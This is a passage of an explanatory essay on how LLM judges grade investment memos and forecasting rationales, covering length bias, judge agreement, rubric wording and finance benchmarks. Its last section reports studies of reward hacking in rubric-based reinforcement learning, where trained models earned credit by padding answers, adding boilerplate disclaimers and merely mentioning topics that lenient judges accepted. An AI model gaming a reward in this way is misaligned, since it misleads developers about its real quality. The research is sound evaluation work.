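| Short, correct, no hedging | 50 | 1.54 | 1.48–1.58 |
| Long, accurate, empty | 0 | – | – |

The judges scored the long, confident, wrong memos far below the honest rationales, so neither length nor a confident tone made up for bad reasoning. But they scored the short, correct memos almost as low, 2.81 points below the honest rationales. Chang and colleagues had decided before collecting data that a gap of more than 0.5 points would count as a bias toward longer text.

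Chang and colleagues infer a sharp penalty below about 60 tokens rather than a steady reward for every extra word. Length and score were essentially uncorrelated among the honest rationales (*r* = −0.077). Memo B has about 65 words, so it would be close to that threshold.

However, their own figures make it hard to blame shortness alone. Of Gemini's 250 honest rationales, 211 were also under 60 tokens, but Gemini's average score was within 0.02 points of the averages for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3. The overall average for all four models was 4.35, so even if every Claude rationale had scored 5, the other three models would have averaged about 4.13. Gemini's short rationales must therefore have averaged about 4 or more, compared with 1.54 for the short control memos.

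The control memos must have lost most of those points for some other reason, possibly because they left out topics. They had no hedges, though one dimension grades the handling of uncertainty, and they may also have left out position sizes or trading limits. If these gaps were the reason, the judges were giving points for coverage, much as if they were working from a list of presence criteria.

Missing topics may not be the whole explanation either. An average of 1.54 over six equally weighted dimensions totals about 9.2 points, and the minimum is 6. A memo with that total that earned a 4 for its use of information would have scored roughly the minimum on everything else, including whether its trades made sense. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate a preference for style from a penalty for incomplete coverage.

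### What agreement between judges measures

The three judges agreed well overall. To measure this, Chang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. For two judges, it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

where *O<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of texts that got score *i* from the first judge and *j* from the second. *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share that would get those scores if someone matched the two judges' scores at random. A disagreement of one point therefore counts once, and a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

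The overall figure, averaged over the three pairs of judges, was 0.72, so the squared disagreements were about 28% as large as chance would produce. Figures for single dimensions ranged from 0.94 for whether the trades were coherent to 0.20 for "constraint awareness", which covers limits such as those on cash and borrowing. Chang and colleagues had set 0.4 in advance as the minimum for reporting a result as a headline finding. A developer looking only at the overall figure would not know that one of the six dimensions was close to useless.

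Judges can agree closely and still give the wrong scores. Two judges who gave every long memo a 4 and every short memo a 2 would have a kappa of 1, regardless of the memos' content. The judges here appeared to share at least one bias, against short memos. The low average for short memos didn't change when Chang and colleagues left out the judge from a control memo's own model family, so favoritism within one family can't explain it.

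The judges agreed well overall, but this did not give a reliable ranking of the models. All three judges put Claude's rationales first, and Claude stayed first when its own scores were left out. But they disagreed on the order of the other three models, whose averages were within 0.03 points of one another. With Claude as the only judge, 27 differences between models on single dimensions would have been statistically significant, but the panel confirmed only 18 of them.

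### When the criterion demands arithmetic

Chang and colleagues suspected that vague wording had caused the disagreement about constraint awareness, because "considers constraints" can be read in many ways. They rewrote the score descriptions for that dimension and left the other five dimensions unchanged. To get a 5, a rationale now had to show the arithmetic, for example by subtracting the cost of a trade from the available cash and comparing the resulting position with the limit.

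GPT-5.5 then rescored 120 cases. Its average score for constraint awareness fell by 0.42 points, and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.60 to 0.81, so the new wording separated the rationales more clearly. Claude had ranked first under the vague wording but now ranked second, behind Qwen3. Some of Claude's earlier lead had apparently come from mentioning the limits in fluent prose without doing the calculations.

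This result is promising, but it comes from one judge, so it doesn't show that the new wording would bring the three judges closer together. More widely spread scores also aren't necessarily more accurate. The arithmetic is at least easy to check, as is Memo B's step from a third of $120m to a $40m shortfall, whereas Memo A's "small changes in growth or discount rates" contains nothing to check.

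### The missing control memo

Memo A is long, accurate and empty, and none of the control memos was all three. The long ones were wrong, and a judge can mark down an error without being able to recognize boilerplate. ValueBlindBench is therefore better evidence that judges undervalue Memo B than that they overvalue Memo A.

The honest rationales may come closer to Memo A than the controls do. An hour of cryptocurrency prices is probably little help in predicting the next move, so many of these rationales may have had little forecasting value, yet the judges gave them an average of 4.35 out of 5. This is speculation, because Chang and colleagues didn't test whether the rationales predicted anything. The high scores may still be fair, because the judges' task was to grade the quality of decisions, and a sensible decision can rest on an uninformative forecast.

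Confidence is even harder to isolate. The confident control memos were also long and wrong, and the short ones differed from the honest rationales in length, hedging and probably coverage. An experiment would have to change only the tone. The EMBER study did something similar for expressions of doubt, but not with investment memos.

The setting also matters, because an error about a cash balance is much easier to spot than an error about whether colleges will renew their contracts next year. A confident but wrong thesis about Larkmoor could easily score better than the wrong memos did here. Chang and colleagues say their results don't carry over to company memos, or to assets other than cryptocurrency, without further tests.

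### Stricter or more generous than human graders

LLM judges can give lower scores than people do. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models answer 43 essay questions from a mock version of the final CFA exam. GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader scored the same 989 answers. The human's average was 68.4 out of 100 and GPT-4.1's was 62.8, although they gave identical marks to about 70% of answers. The questions were worth only 3.5 points each on average, which makes identical marks weaker evidence of agreement.

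GPT-4.1 was harshest, relative to the human grader, on its own answers, giving them 54.4 against the human's 68.5, which is the opposite of self-preference. Shetty and colleagues suggest two reasons for its general strictness. They instructed the judge to be strict and to give partial credit only where the grading instructions allowed it. The reference answers were also usually shorter than the models' answers, which may have led the judge to mark long answers down. Human exam graders may not want length either, since the CFA Institute, which runs the real exam, warns candidates that writing too much is a common pitfall.

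Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. They had three models write a judgment for the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official examiners graded the texts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

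| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners, total | GPT-4o, total | Examiners, use of legal provisions | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a smaller Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners said that the best text looked like a genuine judgment at first glance but not on a careful reading. Between them, the models cited laws that didn't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points, yet GPT-4o gave each text 28 points for its use of the law. A preference for length can't explain this, because GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik's text, which the examiners found too short to follow. Matching by topic is a better explanation, since all three texts cited legal provisions.

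There are only three texts, GPT-4o is an old judge, and the examiners knew that AI had written the texts. They said this hadn't biased them, but nobody can check. Still, a gap of 51 to 77 points per text is far too big for ordinary differences in strictness to explain.

The level of detail in the grading instructions may help explain the contrast with the CFA study. The CFA instructions set out how to earn each point, whereas the Polish criteria were broad headings, such as the legal provisions used. That would fit what happened when Chang and colleagues made constraint awareness more specific. But the two exam studies also differ in subject, language and judge, so the comparison is only suggestive.

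Human graders can disagree with one another just as much. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it minimal credit for that reason, while another treated the section as implied. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, which was much more generous than the first examiner but stricter than the other two. A study with a single human grader, as the CFA study seems to have had, can't show how much of the gap between human and LLM scores is due to the LLM judge.

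### Finance jargon

No published experiment seems to have directly tested how LLM judges respond to finance jargon. Such a test would compare two memos with the same facts, one in plain words and one in jargon. For example, "fewer colleges renewed" could become "churn inflected higher across the education vertical", which adds no information. A judge that consistently scored the jargon version higher would be rewarding the vocabulary.

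The existing evidence is indirect. Payzun and colleagues, writing about financial uses of language models, list well-written but false answers and confident references among the things that can inflate a judge's scores, but they present a checklist rather than an experiment. *FinEval-KR* (2025), a benchmark of financial knowledge and reasoning, describes a tendency for judges to prefer clearly structured text of moderate length even when its reasoning contains errors. This tendency concerns presentation in general rather than technical terms.

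The Polish exam had a separate category for legal terminology, and the scores there don't suggest that GPT-4o gives a special reward for jargon. The examiners gave Bielik's text 0 points because it didn't use legal terms. GPT-4o was too generous and gave it 4, the same as the other two texts.

A judge wouldn't always be wrong to prefer technical terms, because some are more precise than plain words. "Net revenue retention was 85%" is much more precise than "customers are leaving", because it means that existing customers spent 15% less than a year earlier, after counting both cancellations and upgrades. Memo A's "meaningful operating leverage" means that profits should grow faster than sales, but without a figure, neither a reader nor a judge can tell how much faster.

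## Whether highly rated reasoning predicts outcomes

The biases of LLM judges would matter less if highly graded reasoning still came with better forecasts. Checking this requires a large collection of written arguments, each with a grade, a dated forecast and a known outcome. Investment memos rarely have all three, so the best evidence comes from forecasts of world politics.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

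From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which people forecast events, such as whether talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date. Forecasters gave a probability and could add a written rationale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these rationales to test whether good reasoning is associated with accurate forecasts. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question and dropped any under ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

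GPT-4o scored every rationale for sixty reasoning patterns, for about $400 in total. It gave 0 if a pattern was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. The patterns included using past cases to work out a base rate and oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o didn't have to decide whether a rationale was good. The researchers had recorded in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

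They then combined the scores into one number using LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. It chooses the weights *b* that minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - b_0 - \sum_k b_k\, x_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the accuracy of forecast *i* and *x<sub>ik</sub>* is its score on pattern *k*. The first part is ordinary regression, which looks for the smallest squared errors. The second part adds a penalty for every weight, so a pattern that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ removes more patterns. Ten patterns were too rare to use, and 19 of the other 50 got a weight in the model for single forecasts. The researchers fitted that model on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until every question had been in the test group.

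They measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score (the squared error of a probability) with that of the local crowd, the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question. For people who wrote rationales on at least ten questions in a season, they also calculated average accuracy relative to everyone else who had answered those questions.

The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older text-analysis methods, based largely on word lists, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

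A correlation of 0.19 explains only about 4% of the variation, but the score on a single event depends mostly on luck. If an event has a 10% chance of happening and someone forecasts 10%, the Brier score is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck, which is the main reason the correlation for forecasters is higher. It is fairer to compare the text with a forecaster's track record. Accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts in the next, slightly less than the 0.16 for the text. For accuracy over a whole season, the track record was clearly the better predictor, at 0.70 against 0.55. The text is therefore most useful when the writer has no track record, as with a newly released model.

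### What human raters rewarded

In the last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting practice, much like a rubric. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with their own score, using 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pattern score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
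| Average human rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The gap for forecasters could be due to chance, because only 141 people had enough rated rationales, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap for single forecasts.

The human ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count. Length barely correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts (−0.03 in this sample, and between −0.01 and 0.01 in the full one). The raters were experienced forecasters who had already answered the same questions, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain why they favored longer text.

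Random disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak result either. The average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the average of 11 ratings has a reliability of 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33), or about 0.84. The average ratings were therefore fairly reliable, but only weakly related to accuracy.

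Patterns that went with higher ratings usually went with better accuracy too, with a correlation of 0.45 across patterns. But when the researchers fitted all the patterns and length together, the weights that best predicted ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with those that best predicted accuracy. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of lower accuracy, but the raters hardly penalized it.

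The researchers also correctly predicted the direction of the relation for more than 90% of the patterns that were clearly related to accuracy. An expert who writes a finance rubric may similarly choose sensible criteria but weight them wrongly, and PRBench's scores depend on weights that experts assigned by judgment.

The comparison with human raters is somewhat unfair, though. LASSO set its weights using the results of earlier seasons, and the raters had no such help. GPT-4o also had each forecaster's probability, while the raters had only the text. The pattern with the largest positive weight was agreement between the rationale and the stated probability, which the raters therefore couldn't check. So the study gives good evidence that a grader can do better by learning from past outcomes which features of an argument matter, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o reads arguments better than people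 do.

### Vague words, facts and admissions of doubt

Several of the patterns describe the kind of text in Memo A. The table gives their LASSO weights, the change in accuracy when a pattern's score rose by one standard deviation and the other patterns stayed the same. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
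|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Terms | Speculation using words like "could" or "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Abstract Reasoning | Goals and reasons in general, above the details of the case | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| FOG Based | Mostly generalities without facts | 0 | −0.019 |
| Fact Based | Mostly verifiable facts | 0 | 0 |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | Complaints that the situation is too complex to forecast accurately | 0 | 0.011 |

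Speculative wording had a negative weight in both columns, which supports marking down Memo A for "could" and "possible". But a one-standard-deviation increase in such wording worsened the Brier score relative to the crowd by only 0.007.

Factual rationales tended to come with more accurate forecasts, but LASSO gave facts zero weight because they added no predictive information beyond the other patterns. This may be because people who give facts also pay attention to deadlines and reason concretely. Human raters, by contrast, rewarded facts more than any other pattern, with a correlation of 0.64. A rubric with dozens of criteria for individual facts could also give them too much weight.

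Forecasters who complained about complexity were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12, although the researchers had expected them to be less accurate. Perhaps they knew enough to see why a question was hard, or chose less extreme probabilities. They still gave a probability, whereas Memo A's hedges largely replace a forecast.

Memo B would lose points on these patterns because "Revenue will be $460m" counts as extreme confidence, which had the largest negative weight for single forecasts (−0.019). That fits the earlier calculation that its writer overstates what she knows. But a separate pattern for calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight (0.011), so strong language may be justified when an outcome is close to certain.

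### Why poor forecasts are easier to spot

The combined text score was much better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by this score into nine equal groups, from lowest to highest. Accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the first group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth and 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth.

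Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, the crowd says *c* and a forecaster says *p*. The forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is

$$(c - q)^2 - (p - q)^2$$

A forecaster's expected improvement on the crowd's Brier score can't be larger than (*c* − *q*)², where *c* is the crowd's forecast and *q* is the true probability. This limit is tiny when the crowd is nearly right. If the true probability is 10% and the crowd says 15%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.0025 better than the crowd on average, while someone who says 60% scores 0.2475 worse. Even an ideal reader of rationales would therefore find the largest differences among the worst forecasters.

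Bad reasoning may also be easier to spot than good reasoning. A rationale that rests on a hunch, or argues for one outcome while the probability favors another, looks weak to anyone who knows the subject. Two careful rationales can look similar even if only one writer has found the fact that decides the question. This second explanation is a guess, but it would apply equally to investment memos.

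The average forecast scored −0.04, worse than the 0 a person would have scored by repeating the crowd's median. Even the top six groups averaged about −0.02, based on the rounded figures. Good reasoning was mostly associated with avoiding large errors, and usually not with beating the crowd.

A forecast can be worse than the crowd's and still add information, as with Memo B. The study tests this only indirectly, through an experiment on combining forecasts. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only the ten or twenty with the highest text scores. This did little to improve the combined forecast, especially when they used the median, which already limits the influence of extreme forecasts. Ranking people by the average quality of their rationales over the season worked better. A single memo's text score is therefore probably more useful for deciding to reject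 the memo than for deciding to act on it.

### A test on newer questions

GPT-4o's training data covered the years of the tournament, so it might have included the outcomes of the questions. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the old weights to 42,809 rationales from a newer study, whose questions were settled in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The newer study also used a different type of forecast, in which forecasters gave a range of values for a quantity instead of the probability of an event.

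The pattern score still performed well, with a correlation of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. Human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts this time, at 0.19, but worse on forecasters, at 0.33. They also still separated better forecasts from worse ones near the top of the scale, where the pattern score did little to distinguish them.

The raters may have done so much better than those in the tournament because of their instructions. They rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecast, which comes much closer than a checklist to asking about added information. The studies also differed in raters, questions and type of forecast, so the instructions are only one possible explanation. The newer study had many rationales but only 24 questions, so a gap as small as the one between 0.16 and 0.19 could easily reverse on other questions. Ratings still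 correlated strongly with length, at 0.53 for the square root of word count.

The choice of LLM mattered little, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.54 when Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored the tournament rationales. Changing how the researchers requested the scores had a larger effect. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, only 60% of its scores matched those from a single request with all sixty. The researchers suspect that presenting related patterns together helps the model distinguish them. A developer whose judge checks rubric criteria one at a time could test whether checking them together changes the scores.

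The study shows only a correlation. Some people may have chosen a number first and then written a rationale to justify it, and adding a base rate to such a rationale wouldn't improve the number.

### Finance benchmarks with grades and results

Several finance benchmarks record both the quality of a model's reasoning and the eventual outcome. Their published results mostly compare a handful of systems, far too few for a useful correlation between the two.

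Deep FinResearch Bench covers 25 large American companies over two quarters. Haque and colleagues had four AI research agents write reports to match those of professional analysts, using prompts based on the structure of the professional reports. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and depth. The outcome measures include errors in forecasts of company results and in target prices, and the proportion of buy and sell recommendations that were right about the direction of the share price. The table shows the results for the agents and one professional firm.

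| Writer | Average grade (of 4) | Error in company forecasts | Error in target price after six months | Buy and sell calls right after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional firm | 2.84 | 17.1% | 30.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 28.0% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 19.1% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 27.4% | 76.9% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 49.3% | 61.8% |

Haque and colleagues report grades and results for a professional firm and four AI agents. Across all five, better grades went with smaller forecast errors (a correlation of −0.40), but among the AI agents alone, better grades went with larger errors (+0.41). Because removing the firm reverses the correlation, it is very weak evidence. The firm also had the best grade and the worst record on buy and sell calls, but that measure favors anyone who recommends buying everything when most shares rise.

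The natural test would compare the grades and forecast errors of individual reports on the same company and quarter. This would give far more data points and control for how hard each company is to forecast. The benchmark already has the reports, grades and outcomes needed.

Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed with human experts on 80% of pairs of reports, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. This choice makes sense if expert opinion is the standard, but if experts overvalue length, as the tournament's raters did, the judge that agrees with them most may share that bias.

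*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* uses 201,247 investment decisions by 151 fund managers and online commentators. In its main test, models received an investor's profile and information about market events, then wrote an argument and made an investment decision. An LLM judge (the paper gives GPT-5 as an example) graded how faithfully the argument reflected the events and how plausible its logic was. The outcome measures were the share of decisions that made money and the average profit.

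| Model | Use of events (of 5) | Plausible logic (of 5) | Profitable decisions | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 72% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 51% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 46% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 40% | 3.8% |

The study reports these ratings and profits side by side but doesn't correlate them. Plausibility scores couldn't have predicted much anyway, because every model scored about 4. DeepSeek and GPT-5 got the same score for plausible logic, but DeepSeek's average profit was more than four times GPT-5's. Scores for the use of events varied more. DeepSeek scored highest, but Qwen scored lowest and still came second on profit.

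The study's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, four of five models got a perfect outcome score, but the table lists only four models. Subtracting the reasoning scores from the published totals gives outcome scores of 0.15 to 4.35 out of 5, so none of them is perfect.

A stock pick can earn more than another without being based on better reasoning. In one example, Qwen recommended a Chinese stock because a canal was 65% complete, and the stock rose by 11.2%. The expert benchmark, a decision by the fund manager Cathie Wood based on job losses and a government shutdown, gained 3.5%.

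*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports the longest live test of stock picking among these studies. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Each portfolio bought the five stocks with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. The researchers tried a simple request, a structured prompt with set financial measures and weights, and the same structured prompt with a human review, in which a person checked the reasoning and had the model correct its errors.

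The researchers found errors in fluent explanations, and call this the "fluency trap". One model assessed the travel technology group Amadeus using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Another answer gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56. Some answers treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although it can mean the stock is cheap. They deliberately assessed reasoning separately from returns and published no error rates, so their results don't include a correlation between reasoning quality and returns.

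| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Stocks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

This is weak evidence that better reasoning earns higher returns. Human correction did not increase the share of stocks that models classified correctly, and the difference in returns comes from only ten months. The structured prompt told models to apply fixed weights to familiar measures such as valuation and recent price momentum. A spreadsheet using those weights might have earned a similar return without any written explanation. The human corrections also sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month. The researchers limited the models to earlier information, but the first price moves could have influenced anyone who had seen them.

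### Why markets may be harder

Forecasters in the political tournament competed against the last 11 people to answer the same question, whereas forecasters in a market compete against a price set by people with money at stake. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Each model gets the same news and market prices, then gives probabilities with a short rationale. The main scores use only the probabilities, so they measure forecasting skill and give no credit for the rationale.

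On 1,367 events, GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for probabilities taken from market prices. The margin of error on each figure was about 0.006, so the two were effectively equal, and GPT-5 could have achieved much of its accuracy by copying the prices it saw. When Yang and colleagues simulated bets on the forecasts, GPT-5 got back 94 cents for every dollar bet, and none of the other four models they highlight did better. About three quarters of the events were sports, so the results are weak evidence about company research. But in any market where the price is nearly right, (*c* − *q*)² is close to zero, and even perfect reasoning earns almost nothing.

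Company revenue probably lies between the two cases. Professional analysts make the consensus forecasts, but nobody trades directly on them, so their errors may last longer. There is also some evidence that text can carry a signal in markets. Lv's method, which was trained on past returns to interpret analysts' reports, found information that the analysts' own numbers lacked. Like the tournament score, but unlike the judges in ValueBlindBench, it used outcomes to determine which features of the text counted.

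A developer could build a similar score for investment memos, but would have to fit it to the information each memo adds rather than to accuracy alone. In the political tournament, agreement with a teammate had the third-largest positive weight for forecasters, behind attention to timing and agreement between rationale and forecast. A score fitted only to accuracy could therefore favor memos that repeat consensus, like Memo A.

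## What happens when a model is trained on these scores

A rubric that overrates Memo A does limited harm when developers use it only to compare finished models. When they use it as a reward, the model learns to write more memos like Memo A, and a small flaw in the scoring can have a large effect.

### The training loop

Most of the studies below train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge scores each one. The training software compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become slightly more likely and below-average answers slightly less likely. It repeats this with other questions, often for hundreds of steps. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

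In the standard version, the push on answer *j* depends on its advantage:

$$a_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here *R<sub>j</sub>* is the answer's reward, *R̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes four memos on Larkmoor. Three earn 9 of the 20 points on the earlier rubric, and the fourth, otherwise equal, earns 2 more for stating that the outlook is uncertain. The scores are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55. The memo with the extra sentence gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. Because the formula divides by *s*, these advantages would be the same if the sentence were worth 1 point or 10, so when memos are otherwise equal, training reinforces a trivial sentence as strongly as a brilliant one.

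Real memos differ in many ways at once, and the effects of most of those differences on the score cancel out over many questions, but a sentence that reliably earns points keeps its advantage. Suppose 5% of the model's memos contain such a sentence at first, and each training step multiplies the odds that it appears by 1.05. About half of the memos will contain it after 60 steps, and about 95% after 120. The 1.05 is hypothetical, and in practice the rate changes during training.

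Training can also favor generic text because it is reusable. "The outlook is uncertain" fits every company, so every question can reinforce the habit of writing it, while Memo B's finding about college renewals is useful for only one company. Training could reinforce the habit of looking up procurement records, but only if the model sometimes does this unprompted and the rubric gives points for the result.

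### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without improving what developers wanted the reward to measure, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, separates hacking that exploits a judge's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.

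In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

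| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

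On the model's answers before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, a much less alarming figure. It isn't directly comparable with a share of newly credited criteria, but it shows why testing a judge before training can mislead, because training changes the answers and favors whatever the judge is too lenient about.

The results are milder on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. The researchers put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% according to their own table. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

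The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. The shares of each error type below come from medicine and science. The Larkmoor examples are invented to show how the same errors might look in finance.

| Error | Share | Possible criterion | Text a lenient judge might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only one part of the criterion | 32.9% | Names a risk and what it would cost in revenue | "Key risks include competition" |
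| The answer is only on the same topic | 21.1% | States that college renewals have fallen | "Investors should monitor customer retention" |
| The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | Forecasts revenue below consensus | "Downside could come from slower spending" |
| The answer makes the claim without the required support | 16.6% | Explains why the shares are fairly valued | "The shares are close to fair value" |

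In most of the remaining cases, the judge accepted a related but different concept, or fewer items than the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. GPT-5.4 described the errors and a smaller model sorted them, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

If finance judges make the same mistakes, jargon would be an easy way to exploit them. A memo can use words like "churn" or "retention" to stay on topic without making any claim about Larkmoor. This is an inference, since the study included no finance questions.

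The weak judge's scores were no help in deciding when to stop training, because they peaked at or near the end of each run. The researchers found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks for unprompted. Within each run, changes in this gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. When the model was trained on the weak judge's scores, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. This could help a developer whose judge is too lenient, but not one whose rubric is bad, because the method uses the rubric as its standard.

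### When the rubric leaves things out

Memo A earned all 20 points from a judge that made no mistakes, so a better judge can't solve the whole problem. To test for this, the researchers had the panel choose between answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and from the one trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

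When the panel worked without the rubric, it also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Rating | Untrained model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
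| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers think the makeup of the rubrics explains much of this. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria only 8.6%. Here is how often answers met each type before and after training:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
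| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers rose most, and specific facts rose much less than mentions of a topic. Disclaimers carried only 8% of the weight but produced about 22% of the total gain. Specific facts still produced nearly half of the gain, so the model didn't only learn to write filler.

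Risk boilerplate, such as Memo A's "past performance may not continue," is the closest thing in finance to the advice to consult a doctor, because both fit almost any case. If a finance rubric gives points for such sentences, training would probably make them more common, as with medical disclaimers. A model would probably learn to supply specific facts about a company more slowly, because those take research.

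For the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no relation to length. The researchers call their evidence on presence criteria correlational. They didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a second model on rubrics with different weights. They also trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

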